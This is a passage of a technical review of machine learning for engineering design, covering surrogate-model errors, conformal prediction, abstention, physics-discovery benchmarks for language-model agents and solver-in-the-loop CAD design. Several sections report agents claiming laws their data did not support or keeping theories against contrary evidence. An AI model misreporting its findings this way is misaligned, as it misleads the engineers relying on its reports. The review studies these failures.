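Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards what the engineer expected before seeing the prediction. If true strengths have standard deviation s and prediction errors have standard deviation e, the engineer multiplies each predicted advantage by s²/(s² + e²). With s = 1 kN, a predicted advantage of 3 kN with an error of 1 kN shrinks to 1.5 kN. A predicted advantage of 4 kN with an error of 3 kN shrinks to 0.4 kN, so the design with the smaller but more certain predicted advantage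 ranks higher. The correction requires a realistic value for e, which is hard to obtain for an unfamiliar kind of design.

The effect is usually worse far from the training data, because prediction errors are larger there and the search favours designs with large errors. Suppose 90 of the 100 equally strong brackets resemble the training data and have typical errors of 1 kN, while the other ten are unusual and have typical errors of 5 kN. The highest prediction belongs to an unusual bracket about 97% of the time and overstates the strength by about 7.7 kN on average.

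The errors may also all be in the same direction. The quadratic curve understates the sag of every long beam, so a program searching for stiff designs would score long beams too highly. Many programs also improve a design over thousands of steps instead of choosing from a fixed list, which gives them more chances to reach a design for which the surrogate is wrong. A search can exploit errors in a simulator in the same way.

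### Defences and the assumptions behind them

One defence is to train an ensemble of surrogates on the same data from different random starting points and check whether their predictions agree. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because they may all make similar errors. For example, five quadratic curves, each fitted to plenty of spans between 1 and 2 m, would give similar answers at 6 m, all far too low.

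Bayesian surrogates start from an assumption about which relationships are plausible and update it with data. Their uncertainty usually grows with distance from the training examples. But Fannjiang and Listgarten note that this approach does not generally guarantee that a 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time.

The engineer can also measure the distance from a new design to the nearest training examples and reject the design if that distance exceeds a limit. This assumes that nearby designs perform similarly, which is not always true. Zang and Koutsourelakis (2025) note in *Design-GenNO* that changing one pixel in the layout of a two-material composite can greatly change its properties. The measure also ignores anything the data leave out. If the data record only dimensions, a bracket made of a weaker alloy can look identical to a training example. And a strict limit excludes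 the novel designs the engineer is looking for.

Conformal prediction, which Gopakumar and colleagues applied to residuals, can also give a guaranteed error margin for the predicted quantity itself if the engineer knows its true value for some designs. With 99 tested brackets that the surrogate did not train on, the 90% margin is the 90th smallest prediction error. This margin covers a new bracket from the same source at least 90% of the time, because the new bracket's error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. The guarantee holds even if the surrogate is poor, but the margin is then wide.

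The guarantee fails if the new designs come from a different source. Suppose 10% of the tested brackets have long arms, and the surrogate's error on each of these is larger than on any short-armed bracket. The 90% margin then covers little more than the short-armed brackets. If half of the new designs have long arms, it covers only about half of the new designs.

The correction for shifted inputs weights each recorded error by the density ratio, which is how common that kind of design is among the new designs divided by how common it was among the tested ones. Each long-armed bracket gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each short-armed one gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The long-armed brackets now carry half the total weight, so the margin grows until it covers four fifths of their errors, which restores 90% coverage overall. But because the weights are unequal, the tests provide only about as much information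 as 36 equally weighted ones. If none of the tested brackets had long arms, no choice of weights could help, and only an infinite margin would be safe.

The engineer often has to estimate the density ratio, and Fannjiang and Listgarten warn that the estimate becomes less reliable the more the two sets of designs differ. They also describe a version of conformal prediction that accounts for how the training data influence which designs the program chooses. Even so, the correction assumes that the relationship between a design and its performance stays the same. That relationship could change if, for example, the workshop bought steel from another supplier.

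The guarantee also holds only on average across many designs. Because of the optimizer's curse, an engineer who picks the design with the highest prediction out of 100 is more likely than one who picks at random to get one of the ten or so outside the margin. Fannjiang and Listgarten therefore think conformal prediction may be more useful for choosing a design algorithm than for judging an individual design.

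### When a model should decline to answer

An engineer can set a limit on any of these measures to decide when a model should abstain. A stricter limit admits fewer bad designs but discards more good ones. The engineer can use existing data to estimate how many familiar designs a limit would reject, but not how many unfamiliar ones it would wrongly accept, because no dataset covers every kind of unfamiliar design.

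Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether a program trained only on familiar inputs can, given enough of them, approach the best possible detector regardless of which unfamiliar inputs arrive. They proved that this is impossible under several sets of conditions, including some in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. The bracket made of a weaker alloy illustrates the overlap, because a detector that receives only the dimensions cannot distinguish it from a familiar bracket. Their theorems concern classifiers, and they also found conditions under which detection is learnable. The result therefore rules out a detector that works everywhere, but not one that works for a particular family of designs.

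De Campos, Krebs and Gottschalk (2026) tested abstention in *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching*. Their generative model starts with random numbers and the requested performance values. It learns to turn the random numbers into a design in small steps while reducing the performance values to zero. If those values end far from zero, the model has probably handled the request badly, so the remainder serves as an uncertainty score. A second score is computed by setting the remainder to exactly zero, running the model backwards from the design and measuring how closely the result matches the original request.

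In a test with one generated design for each of 1,000 requests, rejecting the 20% with the largest remainders lowered the average error by 8% to 27%, depending on the dataset. An ensemble of five models was less useful. On problems with many design variables, rejecting the designs on which the ensemble disagreed most raised the average error.

De Campos and colleagues also tested requests just beyond the training examples. They measured how often such a request received a worse remainder score than an ordinary one; guessing would give 50%. The rate was 96% for aircraft wing sections, 75% for gas turbine combustors and 73% to 82% for a mathematical test problem. It exceeded 98% for more extreme requests, such as a wing section with negative drag. The model has no governing equations built in. The researchers used learned surrogates to measure the errors of the wing sections and combustors,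 so those results depend partly on the surrogates' accuracy. The other datasets had exact formulas.

Without such a score, the model returns a design for any request. In *Generative Design with Real-time Physics Explainability*, de Campos, Drygala and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for negative drag, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. They also trained a surrogate on 325,485 simulations of airflow around wing sections and tested it on 17,130 others chosen at random from the same collection. The average error was 4.8% for the main component of velocity, but 40% for lift and 121% for drag. Cases where the true value is close to zero can inflate relative errors like these. Still, the surrogate reproduced the broad flow pattern but made larger errors near the wing's surface, so a realistic picture of the flow was weak evidence that the forces were right. De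 Campos and colleagues recommend checking a design with a conventional simulation or a physical experiment if its failure could have severe consequences.

### Broken constraints close to the training data

Generative models can also produce designs that resemble familiar ones but break constraints. In *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023) tested this on 12 engineering tasks. They used generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates designs and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. When trained only on valid designs, the networks produced invalid designs 0.3% of the time for gearboxes, 5% for heat exchangers and 94% for ship hulls.

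They attribute such failures largely to training the networks only on valid designs, although invalid designs often lie close to valid ones. With one method, adding invalid examples to the training data reduced the share of invalid pressure vessels from 1.3% to 0.1%. For ship hulls, 92% of the designs from the best method were still invalid.

*BikeBench* (Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on bicycles described by 64 parameters and checked each design against 40 constraints on geometry, frame strength and the rider's position. The original bicycles, which people had drawn in a design program, broke an average of 2.7 constraints each. About 95% failed one of the strength checks, mostly because many users had never adjusted the tube thickness. A model that imitates these bicycles closely will therefore make weak frames too.

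Most of the methods achieved zero violations when they could call the benchmark's checker up to a million times. Two of them were trained without the constraints and discarded designs that the checker rejected. In a harder version, the models received the test riders' measurements and intended uses only after their last call to the checker. One adversarial network then went from zero to 2.58 violations per design, almost as many as the original bicycles had. A variational autoencoder, another type of generative model, averaged 0.001. Both models had learned from the checker during training, so that access did not ensure good results afterwards.

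BikeBench predicts frame strength with learned surrogates, which its developers trained on finite-element simulations. A score of zero therefore means that the surrogate predicted sufficient strength, and an optimised frame may get that score because of the surrogate's errors.

### Requests beyond the training range

Mu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *GUIDe*, tested whether a program can extrapolate without built-in physical equations. They designed a composite modelled on mother-of-pearl, with hard grains held together by softer interfaces. The engineer requests a stress–strain curve, and the program chooses ten properties of the interfaces. A surrogate model, trained on only 1,669 finite-element simulations, predicts each candidate's curve and the uncertainty of that prediction. The program uses these to estimate the chance that the candidate will match the request within a set tolerance,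 and it samples designs for which that chance is high.

In finite-element checks for 50 ordinary requests, 63.9% of GUIDe's designs met the target. The rate was 60.8% for a diffusion model, which generates designs directly from the requested curve, and 16% for a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the designs with the best predictions.

Mu and colleagues then set four targets unlike any curve in the training data and checked 200 designs for each. One target was 50% stiffer than the stiffest training example, and another was half as stiff as the softest. GUIDe found designs that met each of them, although these two targets specified only the first, elastic part of the curve. For the third target, a very strong but brittle material, GUIDe and the diffusion model had similar success rates, but GUIDe's designs were more varied. The fourth target was a material that deforms at a nearly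 constant stress before breaking suddenly. GUIDe met this target with 10% of its designs, the diffusion model with one of 200 and the genetic algorithm with none.

The genetic algorithm's results for the brittle material show the optimizer's curse. The surrogate predicted that the algorithm's top designs would match the target closely, but none of them did in the finite-element check. Three of the algorithm's 200 designs succeeded, and the surrogate had predicted that all three would miss.

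GUIDe also correctly returned no designs when Mu and colleagues requested two unrealistic curves, a parabola and random noise. The diffusion model generated designs for both, but none matched the requested curves.

These results show that a surrogate without governing equations can sometimes guide a search well beyond its training data. But if only 10% of the designs work, the engineer needs a reliable way to find them. Mu and colleagues could check designs with the same kind of finite-element simulation that produced their training data, though an error in the simulation would affect both the training data and the check. An engineer without a trustworthy simulation would have to build and test the designs.

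### Models that use known equations

Fannjiang and Listgarten recommend building general knowledge into a model, because knowledge that doesn't come from the training data can remain accurate far from it. Zang and Koutsourelakis did this with the equation for heat conduction. Their program, Design-GenNO, arranges two materials to achieve a requested conductivity in two directions. One material conducts heat five times as well as the other. They trained the program on 10,000 arrangements and their computed heat flows, and penalized predictions that broke the equation.

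One test compared Design-GenNO with PoreFlow, a generative model that learns from data alone. When the requested range overlapped the training data, 98% of Design-GenNO's 50 designs met the request, compared with 68% of PoreFlow's. When the range lay entirely outside the training data, the figures were 96% and 44%. PoreFlow had been slightly more accurate than Design-GenNO at predicting conductivity on ordinary test examples, so its accuracy there was a poor guide to how well it would extrapolate.

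The equation may not explain the whole difference, since the two programs also search for designs differently. The extrapolation was also modest. The requested conductivities shifted from 3–4 to 3.5–4.5, and the two materials have conductivities of 2 and 10.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers* (Wei, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) relies on equations even more heavily. Its method, NOVA, trains a network briefly on example problems. For each new problem, it keeps most of the network fixed and recalculates the last layer to fit the governing equations, boundary conditions and initial conditions, which requires no solved examples of that problem. NOVA also tries many network structures and keeps the one that performs best after this adjustment, even if another fits the training data more closely.

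One test involved two chemicals that react and spread across a surface. The networks were trained on random starting patterns and tested on regular geometric ones. NOVA's error rose only from 0.0029 to 0.0046, while the errors of two networks trained only on data rose by orders of magnitude. In another test, the networks were trained on fluid channels with one to three inlets and tested on channels with four. NOVA remained accurate, but the data-only network's predictions were meaningless. Across all the problems, NOVA's errors on unfamiliar cases were 5 to 150 times smaller than those of data-only networks. Wei and colleagues measured these errors against reference solutions instead of relying on small residuals.

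NOVA was also used to guide a generative model towards fluidic chips that need less pressure to push liquid through. In simulations with a conventional flow solver, the required pressure fell by about 15% on average across ten designs. Guidance from a data-only network produced no significant improvement.

NOVA's advantage comes from information that the data-only networks did not receive. An engineer with the right equations and constants can also run a conventional solver on the final design, so the main benefit of a method like NOVA is speed during the search. Like a solver, NOVA needs measured constants for a new alloy or an unfamiliar joint.

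## Experiments: physical laws the model has never seen

In an unfamiliar field, an engineer may have to work out the equations for a solver from tests. Ordinary physics problems make it hard to judge whether an AI agent could do the same, because a language model may already have read the answers. Researchers therefore test agents on physical laws the model has not seen, in one of two ways.

One way to test a model on physical laws it has never seen is to simulate a world whose laws differ from ours and let an agent run experiments in it. This works with the strongest current models, but people invent the laws, usually from mathematics that the models already know. The other way is to train a model only on text written before a certain date and then show it evidence that scientists explained later. Such a model has a real gap in its knowledge, but far less old text exists than modern text,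 so these models are small and weak.

### Experiments in invented worlds

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds in which particles move under unusual forces, and tested 11 language models as agents in them. In some worlds the force fades unusually fast with distance or reverses over time, and in others invisible particles pull on the visible ones.

The agent is told that the laws may differ from ours, but not how. In each round, it chooses the starting positions and velocities of test particles and when to measure them. In many worlds it also sets properties such as their mass or charge. A simulator returns the particles' paths with about 5% noise. The agent can also propose a formula and have a program fit its constants to the data so far. After at most 16 rounds, it submits the law as a short computer program, with an explanation in words.

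A program scores the law by fitting up to five of its constants to the agent's own data and then predicting the paths of particles the agent has not seen. The average squared error must be below 10% of the variance of those paths. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the explanation against a rubric written by people, and the explanation must score at least 9 out of 10. An agent passes a world only if it meets both standards in a single attempt.

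### One law from first experiment to final answer

In the world called "oscillator", a fixed particle alternately attracts and repels a movable probe. The probe's acceleration towards the fixed particle is 0.8 × (p₁/p₂) × cos(πt/2)/r, where p₁ is the fixed particle's source strength, p₂ is the probe's inertia, r is the distance between them and t is the time. Because the cosine changes sign, the force attracts the probe until t = 1, repels it until t = 3 and then attracts it again. The cycle repeats every four time units.

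Suppose an agent releases a probe at rest 8 units from the source, with p₁ equal to p₂. The probe initially accelerates inwards at 0.1. If the force stayed constant over time, the probe would be about 0.8 units closer after four time units. Under the true law, it moves only 0.08 units closer by t = 2 and is back where it started by t = 4. But after 0.2 time units, both laws predict a movement of about 0.002 units. Their predictions differ by about 1%, which is too little to detect through the noise.

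Wiemann and colleagues describe two attempts at this world by Claude Opus 4.7 that differed only in the random seed. In the successful one, the agent began with a general sweep of positions and times and found that the probes' velocities oscillated. In the second round it measured over much longer times, and in the third it concluded that the force itself depended on time and requested a fit. The fit agreed with its formula, and it submitted the law after the fourth round.

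The other attempt also began with a sweep, but the agent inferred from the early motion that the force was simply proportional to 1/r. It then chose experiments too short to reveal the reversal. After its request for a fit failed because of an error, it moved to even shorter times and submitted the wrong law after five rounds, with eleven left. Similarly, an engineer who loaded the recycled-plastic bracket for only an hour could conclude that it does not creep.

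OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also solved this world. Its final answer gave a coefficient of 0.8 (the true value is 0.796) and a period of four time units. Its error on the unseen paths rounded to zero, and its explanation received full marks.

### Accurate predictions with weak explanations

Opus 4.7 passed 50% of the 22 worlds within five attempts and 26% on a single attempt. GPT-5.5 passed 36% within five attempts and 22% on a single attempt. The best models with downloadable weights passed 9% within five attempts.

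GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately than Opus 4.7, with a typical error of 0.002 compared with 0.01. Its explanations scored slightly lower, at 0.59 compared with 0.61, but that difference is within the margin of error. Extra experiments gave better evidence that more accurate predictions do not always come with better explanations, because GPT-5.5's prediction error kept falling after the fourth round while its explanations did not improve significantly. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) later reported a similar pattern with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Adding a scaffold, which is software that organises a model's steps, reduced the prediction error from 0.121 to 0.012, but the explanation score fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51.

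An explanation matters most outside the tested range. In one world, the force is "screened", meaning it almost vanishes at long distances. An older model, DeepSeek-R1, missed the screening and submitted a force proportional to 1/r¹·⁵. With its fitted constant, this force is 15% to 20% too strong at distances of one to two units, but about 15 times too strong at ten units. The answer also failed the prediction test, though it might have passed if the test particles had stayed closer to the source.

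A low explanation score does not always mean that the law is wrong. In another world, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square force that predicted the unseen paths almost perfectly but scored only 5 out of 10. The rubric required it to identify a "fractional" field equation, an unusual rule for how the source's influence spreads. One such equation produces exactly an inverse-square force in two dimensions, with a strength of 1/(2π), or about 0.159, and Qwen3.5 had estimated 0.16. Its force law may therefore have been correct everywhere, in which case it lost marks only for not identifying the equation behind it.

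The agents failed most clearly when they could not see everything that affected the motion. In a world with ten invisible particles, neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 proposed hidden sources in any of the failed attempts that Wiemann and colleagues analysed. In one attempt, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could explain and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. GPT-5.5 instead added a smooth central pull, which absorbed part of the discrepancy. Refitting a model's constants cannot correct this kind of omission, and the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge made a comparable one.

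Wiemann and colleagues also classified each failure on the 11 worlds they have published by its main cause. Of GPT-5.5's 20 failures to predict accurately, they attribute nine to never considering the right kind of law and eight to poor numerical handling of close encounters between particles. Opus 4.7 failed 30 times, most often (in eight cases) because it chose experiments that measured what its favoured law predicted instead of ones that could distinguish that law from a rival. Opus 4.7 itself classified the failures, so the counts are only a rough guide.

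### Newer scores and better experiments

Later work has raised the pass rate by improving how agents choose experiments and revise their theories. In *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent maintains several competing models of a world, each with explicit equations. It chooses experiments on which the models' predictions differ most, and records those predictions before running each one. It then revises the models that failed and discards any revision that contradicts earlier results. GPT-5.5 passed 63.6% of worlds within five attempts with this method and 27.3% without it.

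These figures are not directly comparable with the original ones. Zhao and colleagues describe the test as having 22 worlds, but their five-attempt pass rates are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that they used only the 11 published worlds. One of their runs also continued to round 59, well past the original limit of 16. The tests in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) also differed from the original, with three worlds, 10 rounds and more noise. Yu and colleagues report that their scaffold raised the share of worlds that Gemini 3.7 Flash passed within three attempts from 18% to 36%. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, so the newest models may well score higher than any of these.

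Zhao and colleagues' own experiments allow a fairer comparison, with the same language model analysing the results throughout. When they replaced the chosen experiments with random ones, the average explanation score fell from 75% to 47% and the prediction error rose several hundredfold.

This is useful for engineering because real tests cost money. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) used a language model only to propose possible laws, and a statistical program chose the experiments. The program looks for the experiment for which the proposed laws' predictions differ most, weighting each law by how well it explains the data so far. One task was to find how the speed of a chemical reaction depends on seven inputs, such as temperature and concentration, with at most 25 experiments.

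After 15 experiments, the agent had recovered a standard reaction law almost exactly. For a less common law, in which the reaction speed keeps rising with concentration, it chose a curve that eventually levels off, and its error was more than twice the permitted limit. Only an experiment at high concentration would distinguish the two.

### Changing the law or hiding the context

NewtonBench, introduced by Zheng, Tam and colleagues in 2025, has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. Each task alters a known law but keeps its general form. In a gravitation task, for example, the agent chooses two masses and a distance, and the program returns the force. The altered law might make the force inversely proportional to the distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. In harder tasks, the law is one part of a larger system, so the agent must infer it indirectly.

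Wiemann and colleagues report that leading models at the time solved only about 30% of the complex tasks, and that a little measurement noise halved performance. Yu and colleagues tested three newer models. The best, Muse Glimmer 30B, found the correct formula in 66.5% of all tasks without their scaffold and 72.1% with it. Without the scaffold, it solved 94% of the easiest tasks but only 12.5% of the hardest.

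Yu and colleagues also examined 243 attempts by a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In 25% of them, the agent made claims that its own data did not support. In 16%, it recognised evidence against its theory but kept the theory. The scaffold, which links each theory to the evidence for and against it, reduced these figures to 20% and 10%. An engineer reviewing an agent's work should therefore check its conclusions against the raw measurements, even if the agent ran the tests properly.

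PhysGym, by Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), separates prior knowledge from discovery by controlling how much background information an agent receives about each of 97 physics problems. If an agent solves a problem only when it has that information, it probably relied on remembered physics. But as Wiemann and colleagues point out, PhysGym also gives the agent a list of the variables it can control, so the agent doesn't have to discover which quantities matter. Discovering them can be the hardest part of working out how an unfamiliar machine behaves.

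### Exploration without a question

In all these tests, the agent knows there is a law to find, but an engineer trying out an unfamiliar mechanism may not know that anything unusual is happening. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, 2026) put 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and told them only to explore freely and report what they learned. Fourteen scenes each altered one law, for example by making heavier objects fall more slowly, and a fifteenth followed ordinary physics.

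GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. To count as a discovery, a report had to state the whole law, including the conditions under which it applied, and the recorded experiments had to support every claim. The experiments supported GPT-6 Astra's claims in 97.6% of runs, but those claims usually described only part of the law. In one scene, it established that the red balls it tested attracted each other, but not how the force depended on distance. Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law in 16.7% of runs, but its experiments never supported every claim in a report.

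In one scene, a constant force drives a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object pauses the force for ten time units. GPT-6 Astra was preparing a collision test when the red ball started to move by itself. It postponed the test, timed the delay and checked whether pushing a blue ball would restart the pause, which led it to the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash recorded a similar movement but continued with its original plan.

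When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%. Raising the limit from 100 actions to 500 did not help, because the model usually stopped after about 40. Letting it build instruments did help, raising the rate from 4.8% to 16.7%. In one run, it had to correct a small design through a test. It built a weighing platform, but the red ball drifted off, so it added walls and then obtained steady readings.

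The scene with ordinary physics tested for false alarms. Across all the models, Yang and colleagues' automated judge rejected 36% of the reports on this scene because they claimed a nonexistent law or gave an unsupported explanation. One DeepSeek model concluded that a grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled further across it after the same push. The comparison was unfair because the ball was already moving before each push. An agent investigating an unfamiliar material could produce false reference data in the same way.

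### Models trained on old text

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a modern model to forget everything after 1930 does not reliably remove what it knows. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained Talkie on 260 billion tokens (fragments of words) from text published before 1930, including scientific journals and patents. They converted scanned pages into text with conventional software because modern AI tools for reading scans can insert present-day facts.

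GPT-1900 is a smaller model trained on text from before 1900. Its maker trained it further on physics texts, then rewarded it for reasoning about observations that contradict 19th-century physics. One is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal with an energy that depends on the light's colour, not its brightness. According to its model page, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, this version scored 0.58 on the maker's physics evaluation, and a later version did better. The score does not show that the model reached the new physics from old text alone, because rewarding better explanations can also teach it what a modern physicist would want to hear.

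Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took unusual care to keep later knowledge out of TypewriterLM, the model they trained for *A Language Model from 1913*. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from the old books. To teach the model to follow instructions, they used answers that contained only words from an old source passage and a short list of common words such as "the". GPT-1900, by contrast, learned to follow instructions from answers that a modern model had written freely.

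Luo and colleagues tested these models for leaks by asking them about 1,744 historical events from 1700 onwards. A correct answer about an event after the model's cutoff suggests a leak. The table shows how often each model gave the right year and a correct description.

| Model | Parameters | Text ends | Recalled events before cutoff | Recalled events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
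| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |

The low figures for later events are weak evidence about the two smaller models, which can recall hardly any events from their own period. Talkie's result is more convincing, but Luo and colleagues note that Talkie can name the US president in 1936. They also found that TypewriterLM had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to library catalogues that dated journals by the year the series began, which let later volumes through the date filter. If later physics texts leaked in the same way, a model could repeat an explanation from them and appear to have discovered it.

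The models' weak general ability is a bigger obstacle. On a set of difficult school science questions, where guessing scores about 25%, GPT-1900 scored 24%, TypewriterLM 28% and Talkie 36%. A modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 52%. If a model struggles with school science, its failure to explain the photoelectric effect is weak evidence of what a more capable model could infer from the same texts. Luo and colleagues tested historical recall, language and school science, not engineering design, so their results don't show whether such a model could design a machine invented after its cutoff.

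### From finding a law to making a design

In the simulated worlds of DiscoverPhysics, an agent can sometimes build its own reference data by experiment, even when its training data contain nothing about that world. This could help when nobody has yet measured a property, such as the stiffness of a new joint. But the simulator returns results immediately, every copy of a particle is identical, and the noise follows a simple pattern. With real parts, an agent would have to request bench measurements, which take time, and two samples of the same joint can differ.

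Finding a law is also just one part of design. If an agent discovers how the force in a new kind of spring depends on the spring's length, an engineer still has to choose a spring that fits the available space, survives repeated loading and can be manufactured. Most of these experiments don't test that step.

*Learning to Design Without Prior Data* (Raina, Cagan and McComb, 2023) describes a system that learned to solve engineering design problems without examples of earlier designs. It used a tree search, which tries different sequences of design decisions, and a neural network that learned from the results which decisions to try next. The system then solved several versions of two design problems without retraining.

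The system had a set of permitted decisions and a way to score each result instead of earlier designs. This work shows that a program can do without earlier designs if it has a reliable evaluator, but the evaluator still needs a source for its equations and constants.

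## Experiments: designs corrected by solvers and simulators

Engineers have already written solvers and simulators that can evaluate designs for many ordinary parts and machines. A language model can submit each design to such a program and revise it based on the results, or it can learn from the program's results during training and later propose designs without running it.

Experiments on both methods treat the simulator's results as correct. None of the studies below reports building the designs it counts as successful, so a success rate of 60% means that 60% of the designs passed a computer check.

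### The propose-and-revise loop

The loop starts with a brief that lists the loads, supports, material and limits. The language model writes a design as parameters or as code that draws the part. A solver computes how the design behaves, and a checking program compares the results with the limits. The model receives the violations, usually with numbers, and writes a new version. The loop ends when a design passes or the allowed rounds run out.

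Suppose the shelf bracket must have a safety factor (yield strength divided by highest stress) between 2 and 5, and its steel has a yield strength of 200 MPa. The first design is 2.5 mm thick and has a stress of 480 MPa. Its safety factor is 0.42, so the checker rejects it as too weak. The model's second design is 10 mm thick. Stress falls with the square of thickness, so it is now 30 MPa and the safety factor is 6.7, which is above the range and wastes steel. The third design is 7 mm thick, with a stress of 61 MPa and a safety factor of 3.3, so it passes. The model did not need the bending formula, because the solver applied it.

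*Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) uses the same range of safety factors and divides the work among four agents. A planner turns the brief into modelling steps, and a second agent writes the CAD code. A geometry reviewer looks at images of the part and runs tools that check whether it is in one piece and stays within the allowed space. A structural reviewer runs a finite-element analysis and reports where the stress is too high or material is wasted. The agents can read the results of these checks but cannot change them.

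The benchmark has 20 load cases, each at five sizes and five levels of force, and the agents had up to ten rounds per problem. The researchers tested two Claude 4.5 models and two Gemini 3 models. With finite-element feedback, 49 of 83 designs (59%) had a safety factor in the required range, compared with 6 of 27 (22%) with feedback only on the part's appearance.

Most of the designs that missed the range without finite-element feedback were too strong, so the feedback mainly led the models to remove unnecessary material. It corrected weak designs less consistently. Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer weak designs with feedback, but a quarter of Claude Sonnet 4.5's designs were too weak with or without it. The samples were small.

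The most common failures were geometric. Parts extended beyond the allowed space or consisted of disconnected pieces, and a few had no material where the load or support should act. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the space limit in 86% of its designs, compared with 9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Failures in the finite-element analysis were fairly rare. This pattern is encouraging for unfamiliar fields, because geometric checks need no material data.

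Berger and colleagues also compared their system with topology optimisation, a conventional method in which a program repeatedly redistributes material within the allowed space, without a language model. It took 18.6 seconds on average to solve the same problem, while a single round of the agents' loop took 28.7 seconds. The agents' advantage is that they produce a CAD model an engineer can edit, whereas someone usually has to redraw the optimiser's result.

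### Simulation scores in nine fields

EngDesign, the benchmark in *Toward Engineering AGI*, applies simulation to a wider range of problems. Its 101 tasks cover nine fields, including structures, robotics, control systems and analogue circuits. Most tasks have many correct answers. For example, many different controllers can hold the temperature of a stirred tank steady, so comparing an answer with a single model solution would reject good designs.

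The language model enters its design in a fixed format, and a program passes it to a simulator suited to the task. For a controller, the simulator might compute how quickly the temperature settles and how far it overshoots. The program returns a pass or fail, a score from 0 to 100 and a log of the results. The score gives partial credit, for instance to a controller that is stable but too slow. Each task has a reference design that meets every requirement, so every task can be solved.

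The best of 12 models, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of the tasks on average over three attempts. By field, the best pass rate was 69% in robotics, 50% in structures and 29% in mechanical systems. No model passed any of the five analogue circuit tasks. The most consistent model, OpenAI's o1, passed all three attempts on only 62% of the tasks it passed at least once.

Feedback helped considerably in a separate test on 71 of the tasks, in which four models tried again with their earlier designs and the simulator's logs. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60%. The analogue circuits still failed, so detailed feedback on errors does not always lead a model to a working design.

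People also labelled the causes of three models' failures, sometimes giving one failure several labels. Missing domain knowledge accounted for 32% of the labels for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Violations of stated constraints were about as common, at 32% and 36% respectively, while overuse of memorised solutions accounted for 16% and 11%. Arithmetic errors made up at most 9% of the labels for any of the three models.

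Missing knowledge and overused solutions need different remedies. If a model applies a textbook controller to a tank that responds more slowly than the textbook's, the simulator's log will show the overshoot, and the model can adjust the controller's settings. But if the model does not know what kind of circuit could meet the brief, the log will show only that the current one does not, and the model will need a document, an example or a wider search. Telling the two problems apart is partly a matter of judgement, because a model that lacks the right knowledge may fall back on a memorised design.

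EngDesign's contributors wrote tasks from fields they knew, often using course materials, so the benchmark does not test a domain without data. The models it tested are also out of date. *CAD-bench* (2026), submitted anonymously for review, reports that newer models do much better on simple shapes but still struggle with mechanisms. Its 17 tasks range from a cube to a right-angle gearbox, and it tests the gearboxes by simulating their motion.

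In runs from April 2026, agents that could use software tools averaged 76% on the benchmark's hard static parts, such as flanges and screws, but only 14% on threaded pairs and gearboxes. Models without tools averaged 59% and 4%, though the two groups contained different models. On the right-angle gearbox, the agents' code produced a solid model in 97% of attempts, but the average score was 4%. A rigid bar between a gearbox's axle positions is also a valid solid, but the benchmark gives it zero because it cannot transmit motion.

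### Training against a solver

The propose-and-revise loop leaves the language model unchanged. After the bracket passes, the model is no better at designing the next one and needs the solver's corrections again. Training uses the solver's results to update the model's parameters, so the model may produce better designs at the first attempt.

Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built the training tasks in *PhyCAD* from existing CAD programs. They computed each part's deflection, stress and mass under a fixed load, then removed the exact dimensions from its description. The task was to design the lightest possible part of the same general shape, with limits on all three quantities set about 10% above the original's values, so the original always satisfied them. The language models were first trained on 11,024 solved examples. They were then trained on 62,670 tasks without solutions, making four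 attempts at each, and a program checked every attempt.

The checker assigns each attempt a level from 0 to 3. An attempt gets level 0 if its code did not produce a valid solid, level 1 if the solid violated a geometric requirement, level 2 if the geometry was right but the solver failed or the part violated a physical limit, and level 3 if the part met every requirement. Training rewards an attempt for scoring above the average level of its group of four, and adjusts that reward up or down by at most 0.25 based on how the attempt compares with others at the same level.

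Suppose four attempts reach levels 1, 2, 2 and 3. The average is 2, so the first attempt scores −1 and the last scores +1. If one of the two middle attempts comes closer to meeting the limits on stress, deflection and mass, it scores +0.25 and the other scores −0.25. Training therefore favors the better of two failed designs, but a failed design can never outscore a feasible one from the same group.

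The table gives the share of 3,373 unseen tasks on which each model's design met all the geometric and physical requirements.

| Model | Before training | After solved examples | After solver verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.1% | 37.4% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.7% | 36.6% | 55.7% |
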